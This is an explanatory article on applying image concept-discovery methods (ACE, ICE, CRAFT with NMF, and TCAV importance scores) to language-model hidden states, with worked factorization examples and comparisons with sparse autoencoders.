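# Applying image concept-discovery methods (ACE, CRAFT and NMF) to the hidden states of language models

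## What are hidden states, concepts and sparse autoencoders?

Concept discovery explains a neural network by finding recurring patterns in its internal activity and measuring how much each pattern matters to the output. For example, an image classifier that labels a photograph "fire engine" may depend on the red paint, the wheels or the ladder, and concept discovery is meant to find such features without a predefined list. The best-known unsupervised methods, ACE, ICE and CRAFT, appeared between 2019 and 2023 and were designed for image classifiers. Language models take in text instead of pixels, and whether the image methods still work depends much on the different shape of these models' internal activity.

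### One sentence inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer first cuts a sentence such as "The river burst its bank" into tokens, the words or parts of words that the model processes. If each word is one token, this sentence has five. The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is in the hundreds or thousands. At this point "bank" has the same vector it would have in a sentence about loans.

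The five vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update, and the model adds the update on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of AI models, write layer ℓ as follows, leaving out normalization:

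h′_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

The vector at any depth is the starting vector plus every update so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. The survey credits *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) with the picture of it as a shared channel that all parts of the model read from and write to. A hidden state is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. A model with 32 layers produces 160 hidden states for the five-word sentence, in addition to the five starting vectors. After a few layers, attention may have carried information from "river" to "bank", so the hidden state for "bank" can represent the side of a river rather than a lender.

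Inside the MLP block there is a second set of numbers that researchers often study. The block computes

Δh = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

W₁ expands the *d* numbers into a much longer list, σ acts on each entry separately, and W₂ brings the result back down to *d* numbers. The entries of the long list after σ are the MLP activations, and each entry is a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron's whole effect as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. In the original transformer, σ was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so MLP activations could not be negative. Many newer models use a gated version whose activations can be positive or negative. Hidden states contain negative entries in both kinds of model, which is a problem for any method that assumes there are none.

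A convolutional image classifier is structured differently from a language model. ResNet-50, a standard example, turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of cells at its last convolutional layer. Each cell holds 2,048 numbers and corresponds roughly to one region of the picture. A pooling step averages the 49 cells into a single vector, and a final linear layer converts that vector into scores for a fixed list of classes, usually 1,000. This structure makes it easier to look for concepts because each image has a single vector, a concept can affect only a short list of outcomes, and the network can process a crop of a photograph as an image in its own right.

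A model that generates text has no pooling step. It keeps one vector per token however long the text is, and at each position it gives a probability to every token in a vocabulary of many thousands. It then appends a token and repeats the process. Text classifiers fall between text generators and image classifiers, but seem much closer to image classifiers. For example, BERT, an early transformer that researchers often adapt for classification, adds a special classification token to the text and uses that token's last hidden state to choose from a short list of classes.

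### Why look for directions?

The simplest approach is to interpret single neurons. This sometimes works, but often a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. One neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

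The problem goes deeper for the residual stream, because its individual coordinates have no special status. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thought experiment about word vectors. If we multiply all the vectors by an invertible matrix and apply the inverse matrix to the weights that come next, the model's outputs stay the same, but every coordinate now measures something else. There is therefore no reason to expect an individual coordinate to mean anything. In MLPs and convolutional networks, the activation function treats each neuron separately, which can encourage features of the input to line up with individual neurons.

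Even with that incentive, features often don't line up. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

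This packing causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one picks up about 0.31 of whatever its neighbour contributes. The interference seldom matters if the features are rarely active together, and a nonlinear step such as ReLU can filter out much of it. High-dimensional spaces also have far more room, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

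Whether features count as superposed can also depend on the decoder used to read them back. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) count features as superposed only if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a stated type can still recover each one to a given tolerance. In their smallest example, two features share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all the variation in both, while every linear decoder misses at least half.

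Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, though, so they don't prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that even perfectly perpendicular features make neurons look polysemantic if the features are rotated away from the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues give another example, with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

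In 2026 several researchers returned to studying neurons and found them easier to interpret than their reputation suggested. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the learned dictionaries that had largely replaced them. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

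Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert blocks of a newer Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. A follow-up by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss across 23 open models. It found that the share of neurons needed per token falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the number needed rises, with the largest Gemma 3 model needing about twenty times as many as the smallest, so a description of one token in terms of neurons gets longer as models grow.

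I think these results make neurons a serious baseline for any concept method. We still need directions, because the results concern MLP neurons, and the hidden states of the residual stream have no neurons.

A concept vector is a direction in activation space, a list of *d* numbers, that a method proposes as one interpretable unit. (Clustering methods propose regions instead, and the centre of a region can serve as the vector.) The idea rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction, that the activation's extent along that direction shows how strongly the concept is present, and that adding the direction to the activation pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. A classic example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Barez and colleagues list a fair number of counterexamples,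 including features spread over several interacting subspaces, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. They also note that a concept need not have a human name, since a network may consistently reuse information that people have no word for.

### The four-step pipeline

Unsupervised concept methods mostly follow the same procedure, whatever the network. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure in four steps and introduces an open-source Python library of the same name that runs them on language models.

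1. **Collect activations.** The researcher splits the model at some layer. The first part turns inputs into activations, and the second part turns activations into outputs. Running *n* pieces of input through the first part gives *n* vectors, which become the rows of a matrix A.
2. **Learn a dictionary.** An algorithm approximates A as UVᵀ. The columns of V are *k* concept vectors, and each row of U holds the coefficients, the amounts of each concept in one activation. Row *i* of A is then roughly uᵢ₁v₁ + uᵢ₂v₂ + … + uᵢₖvₖ.
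3. **Interpret each concept.** Someone looks at the inputs with the largest coefficients for a concept and gives it a label. A language model often does this job now.
4. **Estimate importance.** A score measures how much each concept affects the output, for example through the gradient of the output with respect to the coefficient.

The second step has the most methods to choose from. Interpreto offers k-means clustering, principal component analysis, non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), Semi-NMF (which allows negative activations) and several kinds of sparse autoencoder. It can also use neurons as the concepts without learning any.

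Two worked examples from the library show how the method's steps vary between text models. The first uses DistilBERT, a small classifier that sorts news items into four topics. Poché and colleagues took 1,000 items, kept only the hidden state of the classification token, grouped the items by predicted topic and learned 20 concepts for each group with Semi-NMF. They then used gradients to rank the concepts. The top five for Sports scored between 0.07 and 0.112, with labels about game events, scores and record-breaking achievements. Some labels for other topics were much vaguer, such as "Recurring topics and formal reporting language".

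The second example uses Qwen3-0.6B, a small generative model. Each token of 100 news items was a row of A, and Semi-NMF again learned 20 concepts. The first ten labels include "Proper Noun Indicators", "Named Entity Indicators" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities", which are hard to tell apart. Because there are so few texts and the labels depend on the wording of the prompt, it is unclear whether the dictionary or the labelling causes the overlap. Poché and colleagues skipped the fourth step because importance scores are less informative for a global analysis of a generative model.

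The software can run all four steps of the recipe on text and produce an answer. It is harder to determine which steps give results that still mean what they did for images.

### Sparse autoencoders

For language models, the main rival to factorization at the second step is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. For one activation **a**, written as a row, and with their decoder matrix renamed Vᵀ, it is

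**u** = ReLU(**a**W + **b**),  **â** = **u**Vᵀ + **c**,  loss = ‖**a** − **â**‖² + α‖**u**‖₁

The encoder, on the left, computes the coefficients **u**. The decoder, in the middle, rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a constant vector **c**. Apart from the constant, this is again A ≈ UVᵀ with non-negative U. The loss adds the squared rebuilding error to a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, with α setting the balance. The dictionary of concept vectors is usually overcomplete, meaning it has more vectors than the activation space has dimensions.

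To see what the penalty does, suppose the dictionary holds three vectors in two dimensions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The first two vectors rebuild it perfectly with coefficients 1.2 and 1.6, and the third rebuilds it perfectly alone with coefficient 2. The penalty is 2.8α in the first case and 2α in the second, so training favours the single concept. Designers typically fix the length of each concept vector at one. Otherwise the SAE could shrink its coefficients and stretch its vectors to match, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser. The penalty also tends to make coefficients too small even when a concept is clearly present. One popular variant, the Top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest coefficients.

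Bricken and colleagues tried several classical dictionary-learning algorithms before choosing SAEs for two reasons. The first was scale, since they trained on 8 billion activations from an MLP layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 concepts. A classical algorithm typically solves a new optimization problem to find each activation's coefficients, whereas a trained encoder computes them in one pass. Second, they worried that classical algorithms are too strong and might recover features that the model itself cannot use. An SAE's encoder closely resembles an MLP layer, so the model's next layer could plausibly extract the same features.

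This second argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a trained SAE has found the features the model uses. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues constrained SAEs so that their directions barely moved from a random starting point. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

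## How do ACE, ICE and CRAFT find concepts in an image classifier?

ACE, ICE and CRAFT each take a trained classifier and a set of images from one class, such as "police van", and return a short list of concepts with a score for each. They share the four-step pipeline and differ mainly in how they cut up the images and turn activations into concepts. Earlier methods needed someone to collect example images of a concept before they could score it, so they could not find concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

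### ACE: segment, cluster and discard

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, short for Automated Concept-based Explanations. According to Schwalbe's review of the field, *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), ACE was the first unsupervised method to look for concepts spread over many neurons.

ACE starts with 50 images of one class. It splits each image into segments using SLIC, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. ACE runs SLIC on each image at three resolutions, with 15, 50 and 80 segments, which gives about 145 segments per image, or 7,250 for the class. The coarse segments tend to contain whole objects, while the finer ones tend to contain parts or patches of texture.

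The classifier accepts only images of a fixed size, so ACE enlarges each segment to that size, ignoring its original proportions, and fills the space around it with flat grey. It then runs the segment through the network and records the activations at one layer. Ghorbani and colleagues used a late layer of the classifier Inception-V3 because it gave the best compromise between earlier layers, which are better at matching colours and textures, and later ones, which are better at matching objects. ACE treats two segments as similar if their activation vectors are close together.

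Next, k-means sorts the segments into 25 clusters, each of which is a candidate concept. The algorithm places 25 centres in activation space, assigns each segment to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its segments. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

Many segments are meaningless, so ACE keeps only the 40 nearest to each cluster's centre. This leaves at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments, or about 14%. ACE also removes clusters that are too rare in the class. It keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than half of the images, if they come from more than a quarter of the images and number over 50, or if they number over 100. These counts must refer to the clusters before trimming, since no cluster has more than 40 segments afterwards. This rule removes clusters such as patches of grass that all come from one photograph. Finally,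 ACE scores each remaining concept with TCAV, which measures how often a small change towards the concept would raise the class score.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 ImageNet classes and tested the concepts on people. In an intruder test, 30 participants saw six images at a time and picked the one that didn't belong. On average, they got 14.9 of 15 questions right (99%) when the images came from ACE's concepts, and 14.6 of 15 (97%) when the images came from concepts that people had labelled by hand. Guessing would give 17%. In another test, 30 participants chose between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, and picked the concept 95.6% of the time. They also described it in one word, and on average 56% gave the most common word or a synonym. The two most common words covered 77% of the answers. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person"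 and eight wrote "face" or "head".

These are good results, but the participants saw only the clearest examples, because ACE had already discarded most of the segments and kept those closest to each centre. Their high agreement is weak evidence that the concepts cover everything the network represents.

The researchers also used 1,000 validation images to check whether the classifier relies on the concepts. Removing the five highest-scoring concepts caused errors on more than 80% of the images that the network had classified correctly. Adding back only those five restored about 80% of the original accuracy. They also pasted segments of a class's top four concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network assigned the right class to more than 80% of these collages for 20 of the 100 classes, and to more than 40% for over half of the classes. Random guessing among the network's 1,000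 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. It seems that the network can often recognize a class, such as zebra, from pieces of its concepts even when they are jumbled.

Some concepts were surprising. For "basketball", the players' jerseys scored higher than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images the researchers checked contained a jersey. Other concepts were near-duplicates. One class had separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea, and it's unclear whether the network treats these differently or k-means divided one concept into three. A few clusters made no sense to people, though none ranked among the top five for any class.

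ACE also uses k-means, which puts each segment in exactly one cluster. A segment that shows both a wheel and red paint therefore has to count as one or the other, and better filtering cannot fix this limitation.

### ICE and CRAFT: factorize instead of clustering

ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanation), published in 2021, replaced clustering with matrix factorization. It uses the whole image, and each cell in a convolutional layer's grid supplies one row of A, so a photograph gives 49 rows at the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. ICE's developers compared several ways of reducing A to a few concepts and found that NMF was best for both interpretability and fidelity to the model. Because each row has a known place on the grid, the coefficients for one concept also form a rough map of where it appears in the image.

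Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) object in *CRAFT* that ICE ties concepts to locations, so that grass at the bottom of an image counts as a different concept from grass at the top. This objection seems too strong. All cells share one dictionary, and a row of A does not record which cell it came from, so ICE would separate the two patches only if the network's activations for them differ. A more serious problem is that a cell's vector also depends on pixels well outside its region, which makes it harder to get a vector for grass alone.

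CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization) returns to cutting up images, as ACE does, but uses random crops instead of segments. The grey filling in ACE can create artefacts, because the network responds to the grey as well as to the segment. An enlarged crop needs no filling, and modern classifiers are usually trained on many crops.

CRAFT also selects images differently, using those that the model assigns to the class, whether or not the model is right. Fel and colleagues want to explain what the model does, and using only correctly classified images would hide its biases and failures.

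Each crop goes through the first part of the network, and average pooling turns its grid of activations into one vector. These vectors form the rows of A, one per crop. NMF then looks for the U and V that minimize

½‖A − UVᵀ‖²,  with U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0,

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts in all their experiments.

### A factorization by hand

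Suppose the class is "fire engine" and the layer has only three channels, which respond to round shapes, shine and the colour red. Four crops give these activations:

| Crop | Round | Shiny | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

We want to write each row as a sum of two non-negative concepts, each multiplied by a non-negative amount. Crop 1 has no red, and no term in the sum can be negative and cancel out red from another, so any concept present in crop 1 must have zero red. By the same reasoning, any concept present in crop 2 must have zero roundness.

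A concept present in both crops could therefore contain only shine. But then crop 1 would need another concept for its roundness and crop 2 would need another for its red, which makes three. With two concepts, each of these crops must contain just one, and the concepts must be proportional to the crops themselves:

**v₁** = (2, 1, 0), a shiny round thing, and **v₂** = (0, 1, 2), a shiny red thing.

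Crop 3 is **v₁** + **v₂** and crop 4 is 2**v₁** + **v₂**, so the rows of U are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1), and UVᵀ equals A exactly. A person who looked at the crops with the highest coefficients for each concept would probably label the concepts "wheel" and "red paint". Both vectors include the shiny channel, so they are not perpendicular, which NMF allows.

This solution is unique, apart from the order and scale of the concepts, but only because crops 1 and 2 each contain a single part. With only crops 3 and 4, the wheel and the paint would still rebuild both crops perfectly, but so would a dictionary made of the crops themselves, (2, 2, 2) and (4, 3, 2), and NMF would not favor the more sensible answer. Besides providing examples to look at, small crops make it more likely that some rows of A contain only one part, which NMF needs to separate the parts.

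On real data no exact solution exists, so a solver looks for a good approximation. It holds V fixed and finds the best U, then holds U fixed and finds the best V, and repeats. Each step is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one. The joint problem is NP-hard, and alternating between the two steps finds only a local minimum, which can depend on the starting point. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the solution isn't guaranteed to be unique, though they saw little variation between their runs.

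### New images, concept maps and recursion

Once V is known, CRAFT can describe any new image with the same concepts. It keeps V fixed and finds the non-negative coefficients that best rebuild the image's activation **a**, which is a non-negative least squares problem.

For example, let **a** = (3, 1, 0) in the fire-engine layer. Ordinary least squares gives about 1.42 of the wheel and −0.08 of the paint. A negative amount of paint has no clear meaning. Non-negative least squares rules it out, so its best fit is 1.4 of the wheel and no paint.

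The coefficients give the amount of each concept in an image but not its location. CRAFT locates a concept with a concept attribution map, a heatmap of the pixels that most affect that concept's coefficient. Many heatmap methods need the derivative of the coefficient with respect to each pixel, which is awkward to compute because the coefficients come from a solver rather than a formula.

CRAFT gets around this with implicit differentiation. At the solution, a set of optimality conditions F = 0 holds. If A changes slightly, the solution must change in such a way that the conditions still hold, and this determines the derivative:

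∂(solution)/∂A = −(∂₁F)⁻¹ ∂₂F

Here ∂₁F is the derivative of the conditions with respect to the solution, and ∂₂F is their derivative with respect to A. Ordinary backpropagation then carries the result from the activations back to the pixels.

In the fire-engine example, the constraint keeps the paint coefficient at zero for small changes near **a** = (3, 1, 0), so the derivative of that coefficient is zero. The wheel coefficient is (2a₁ + a₂)/5, with derivative (0.4, 0.2, 0). Without the constraint, the wheel coefficient's derivative would be about (0.42, 0.17, −0.08), and a heatmap would show red pixels as evidence against a wheel.

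In one of Fel and colleagues' examples, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". An ordinary heatmap showed which parts of the image the network was sensitive to, but not why. The two most influential concepts CRAFT found were dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow. The astronaut's suit had apparently activated the ski-pants concept.

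CRAFT's last addition is recursion, which addresses the choice of layer. Near the end of a classifier, the activations for one class become more similar because the network has to separate the classes. Parts that were distinct in earlier layers may merge into one concept that makes little sense to a person. CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for such a concept, collects their activations from an earlier layer, and runs NMF again to split the concept into sub-concepts.

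Fel and colleagues tested recursion on 36 people who work in machine learning and 37 who do not. Participants looked at five crops and tried to find the intruder, which came from a different concept of the same class. The experts found it 70.2% of the time for the original concepts and 74.8% for the sub-concepts, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The non-experts found it 61.1% and 67.0% of the time (p = 0.043). When asked whether a crop fitted better with the concept or the sub-concept, both groups chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. Recursion therefore helps, but only slightly on the intruder test.

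The intruder scores are far below the 99% that Ghorbani and colleagues report for ACE. The gap suggests that near-perfect scores depend on how hard the intruder is to spot. It doesn't show that ACE's concepts are clearer, because the two tests used different images and intruders.

### Do the explanations help people predict the model?

A concept can be easy to recognize and still tell people little about the classifier. Fel and colleagues therefore measured simulatability, using an existing benchmark with three tasks. Participants studied images with the model's predictions and an explanation of each, then predicted the model's output on new images without explanations. Each person did this three times, studying five images and predicting the output for seven each time.

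The benchmark divides the participants' average accuracy by that of people who studied the same predictions without explanations. A score above 1 means the explanations helped. Grad-CAM, a widely used method included here for comparison, produces a heatmap for the predicted class.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
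| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

In the husky task, participants have to work out a classifier's bias. CRAFT raised their accuracy from about 62% to 94%, well above ACE and every heatmap method. In the leaves task, which uses plants that untrained people find hard to tell apart, CRAFT's advantage was small, since the best heatmaps scored 1.13. In the fox task, which concerns the model's more complex failures, people who saw CRAFT's explanations did worse than people who saw none (52% against 60%), and no method clearly beat the baseline.

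Each concept condition had only 22 to 32 participants per task, so small differences between the scores mean little. The large gain on the husky task is more convincing, but one simple bias explains much of the model's behaviour there. CRAFT seems to share a weakness with heatmaps, which *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) describes as good enough to expose biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones.

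### The same equation with different constraints

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that ACE and CRAFT solve the same problem under different constraints. Both choose U and V to minimize ‖A − UVᵀ‖², although ACE sorts segments into groups and CRAFT breaks crops into parts. The same holds for principal component analysis (PCA), which ICE can also use, and for sparse autoencoders.

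| Method | Constraint | Image method that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | Each row of U has a single 1 and is otherwise 0 | ACE |
| PCA | The concept vectors are perpendicular and of length 1 (VᵀV = I) | A variant of ICE |
| NMF | U and V have no negative entries | ICE and CRAFT |
| SAE | A neural network computes U from A, with at most K non-zero entries per row | None of the three |

Running the other methods on the four fire-engine crops shows how much the constraint matters. The best k-means solution with two clusters puts crop 4 in its own cluster and groups the other three. The centre of that group is (1.33, 1.33, 1.33), so a pure wheel, a pure patch of paint and a mixture of the two become examples of one concept that resembles neither part. The squared error is 6, while NMF reconstructs the crops perfectly.

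PCA also rebuilds the crops perfectly. It subtracts the average crop and then finds the perpendicular directions along which the crops vary most, which are about (0.87, 0.48, 0.10) and (−0.28, 0.31, 0.91). The second direction means roughly "more red and less round than average", which is accurate but doesn't correspond to any part of a fire engine. When all the images come from one class, PCA may also miss a concept they share. If a head appears about equally strongly in every picture of a dog, for example, it contributes almost no variation.

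SAEs look least like the others, but they are closely related to NMF. Take a fixed dictionary V, start with all coefficients at zero, and move the coefficients a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Then replace any negative values with zero. For one activation **a** and step size η, the result is

**u** = ReLU(η **a**V)

This step has the same form as an SAE encoder, with ηV in place of the learned weights W and no bias. An NMF solver repeats such steps until the coefficients stop changing, while an SAE has to compute them in one pass. For crop 1, a single step of size 1/6 gives 0.83 of the wheel and 0.17 of the paint, because the two concepts overlap in the shiny channel. Further steps would bring these to the correct values of 1 and 0. An SAE can learn weights and biases that reduce this kind of error, but it has to use the same ones for every activation.

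Fel and colleagues compared PCA, k-means and NMF on the penultimate layer of three image classifiers (EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2). They averaged the results over ten ImageNet classes, with 16,000 samples per class.

| Measure | Network | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error (lower is better) | EfficientNetV2 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Relative error | ResNet-50 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
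| Relative error | MobileNetV2 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Sparsity (higher is better) | EfficientNetV2 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Sparsity | ResNet-50 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Sparsity | MobileNetV2 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Out-of-distribution score (lower is better) | EfficientNetV2 | 2.44 | 1.76 | 1.98 |
| Out-of-distribution score | ResNet-50 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Out-of-distribution score | MobileNetV2 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

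The ranking by error follows almost entirely from the methods' constraints. When activations are non-negative, the k-means centres are too, so every k-means solution is also a permitted NMF solution. PCA can always match or improve on an NMF solution, because it also sums *k* directions but has no sign constraint. The more useful result is that NMF's error is within 0.03 of PCA's on all three networks, so requiring non-negative values adds little error. But even PCA's error is more than half the size of the activations, so all three methods leave out a lot.

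The sparsity scores evidently give the share of coefficients that are zero, although Fel and colleagues define sparsity as the share that are not zero. By their definition, PCA should score 1 because it uses every concept for every image, and k-means should score close to 0 because it uses only one. The reported scores are the reverse. The k-means score of 0.95 then equals 1 − 1/20, which implies 20 concepts. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025) supports this reading, since its sparsity scores with 20 concepts are 0.95 for k-means, 0.00 for PCA and 0.63 for NMF.

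If that is right, NMF uses about 6 of its 20 concepts for a typical EfficientNetV2 activation and about 11 for a typical ResNet-50 activation. NMF is sparser than PCA, but explaining one ResNet-50 image would still require considering about half the dictionary.

The out-of-distribution score measures how far a rebuilt activation lies from the nearest real ones. A high score suggests that the second part of the network is receiving inputs unlike its usual ones. K-means does well because it rebuilds each activation as the average of a group of real ones. PCA does worst, perhaps because it can produce negative values that a ReLU layer never outputs. NMF matches k-means on two networks and falls between k-means and PCA on EfficientNetV2. K-means and NMF also found more consistent concepts than PCA when Fel and colleagues changed the sample of images.

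Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF is the best compromise, which is reasonable given these numbers. They also tried different layers of ResNet-50 and found that the last layer, which people applying these methods already used, generally gave the best results. They did not include SAEs in the numerical comparison. The paper uses one SAE to supply example images, but it has ten concepts, far fewer than the SAEs that researchers use on language models.

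None of these measures shows whether the classifier would still make the same predictions from the rebuilt activations. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ResNet-34 by taking images the network had classified correctly, replacing their activations with UVᵀ and running the rest of the network. For the class "Train", accuracy with CRAFT's factorization fell from 100% to 40%. The NMF loss weights errors in all channels equally, but the classifier may give some channels much more weight, so a small error in one of those channels can change the prediction.

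FACE's remedy is to add a penalty to the loss:

½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ KL(h(A) ‖ h(UVᵀ))

Here h(A) is the class probabilities that the rest of the network computes from A, KL measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this change, accuracy stayed at 100% for every class in the test. FACE also ranked the concepts differently from CRAFT. Its most important concept for "rabbit" was the fur on the body, whereas CRAFT's was the head.

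Bhusal and colleagues found a real weakness in CRAFT, since a concept's score means little if the rebuilt activations lead to a different prediction. But FACE is trained directly to match predictions, so its success on that test is unsurprising. Two different dictionaries can lead to the same prediction, so matching predictions does not show which is closer to how the network works.

### What the methods assume

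NMF needs non-negative activations because it approximates each entry of A with a sum of non-negative terms. If an entry is −3, the closest NMF can get is 0. CRAFT assumes the activations are non-negative, which is true of networks that end each block with a ReLU but not of many newer image models. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) compared concept methods on ConvNeXt, DINO, SigLIP and ViT in *Archetypal SAE*, and had to replace NMF with variants that accept negative activations. SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately than those variants at the same sparsity, but their dictionaries varied more between training runs.

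ACE and CRAFT, which cut up images, also assume that the input can be divided into pieces that make sense on their own, such as a crop of a wheel. NMF may also depend on some pieces containing one part without the others, as in the fire-engine example. Ghorbani and colleagues experimented only on images because pixels are easy to group into meaningful units, and they left text for future work.

All three methods explain one class at a time. The rows of A come from images of that class, and a concept's importance is its effect on that class's score. If the network uses the same wheel feature for fire engines and police vans, the run for each class finds its own version of the feature, and the methods don't link the two versions.

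Working on one class also keeps the list of concepts short. ACE starts with 25 clusters and CRAFT uses 25 concepts, few enough for a person to look through them all. For all 1,000 ImageNet classes, CRAFT would produce 25,000 vectors in ResNet-50's 2,048-dimensional space, so the combined dictionary would be about twelve times overcomplete.

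## How is a concept's importance to the output measured?

Clustering and factorization find vectors that rebuild the activations well, but their objectives don't include the model's output. Fel and colleagues give the example of a St Bernard photographed on grass. The activations may represent the grass, so a "grass" concept helps to rebuild them, but the network might recognize the dog just as well without the grass. Similarly, asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, so its segments should form a coherent cluster. But when Ghorbani and colleagues scored ACE's concepts for police vans, they found that the lettering of the word "Police" was important and the asphalt was not.

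*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a network encodes a concept from whether it uses the concept for its prediction. Importance scores address the second question. All of them are computed by changing the amount of a concept and measuring how the output responds, but they differ in the size of the change and in how they summarize the response.

### TCAV counts how often a concept helps

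ACE and ICE use a score from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). Let **a** be the activation for one input and g(**a**) the score that the rest of the network gives to a class. This score is usually the logit, the raw number that the network later converts into a probability. The sensitivity of the class to a concept vector **v** is the directional derivative

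S = ∇g(**a**) · **v**

If S is positive, a very small step from **a** in the direction of **v** raises the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which S is positive. If a step towards "stripes" raises the zebra score for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score for stripes is 0.9. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect, and a score near 0 means that moving towards the concept usually lowers the class score.

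In the original method, a person supplies example images of the concept, and a linear classifier learns to separate the activations of those examples from the activations of random images. The concept vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. Any set of images produces a vector, which may be meaningless, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times with different random images. They keep the concept only if its average score across these runs differs significantly from 0.5.

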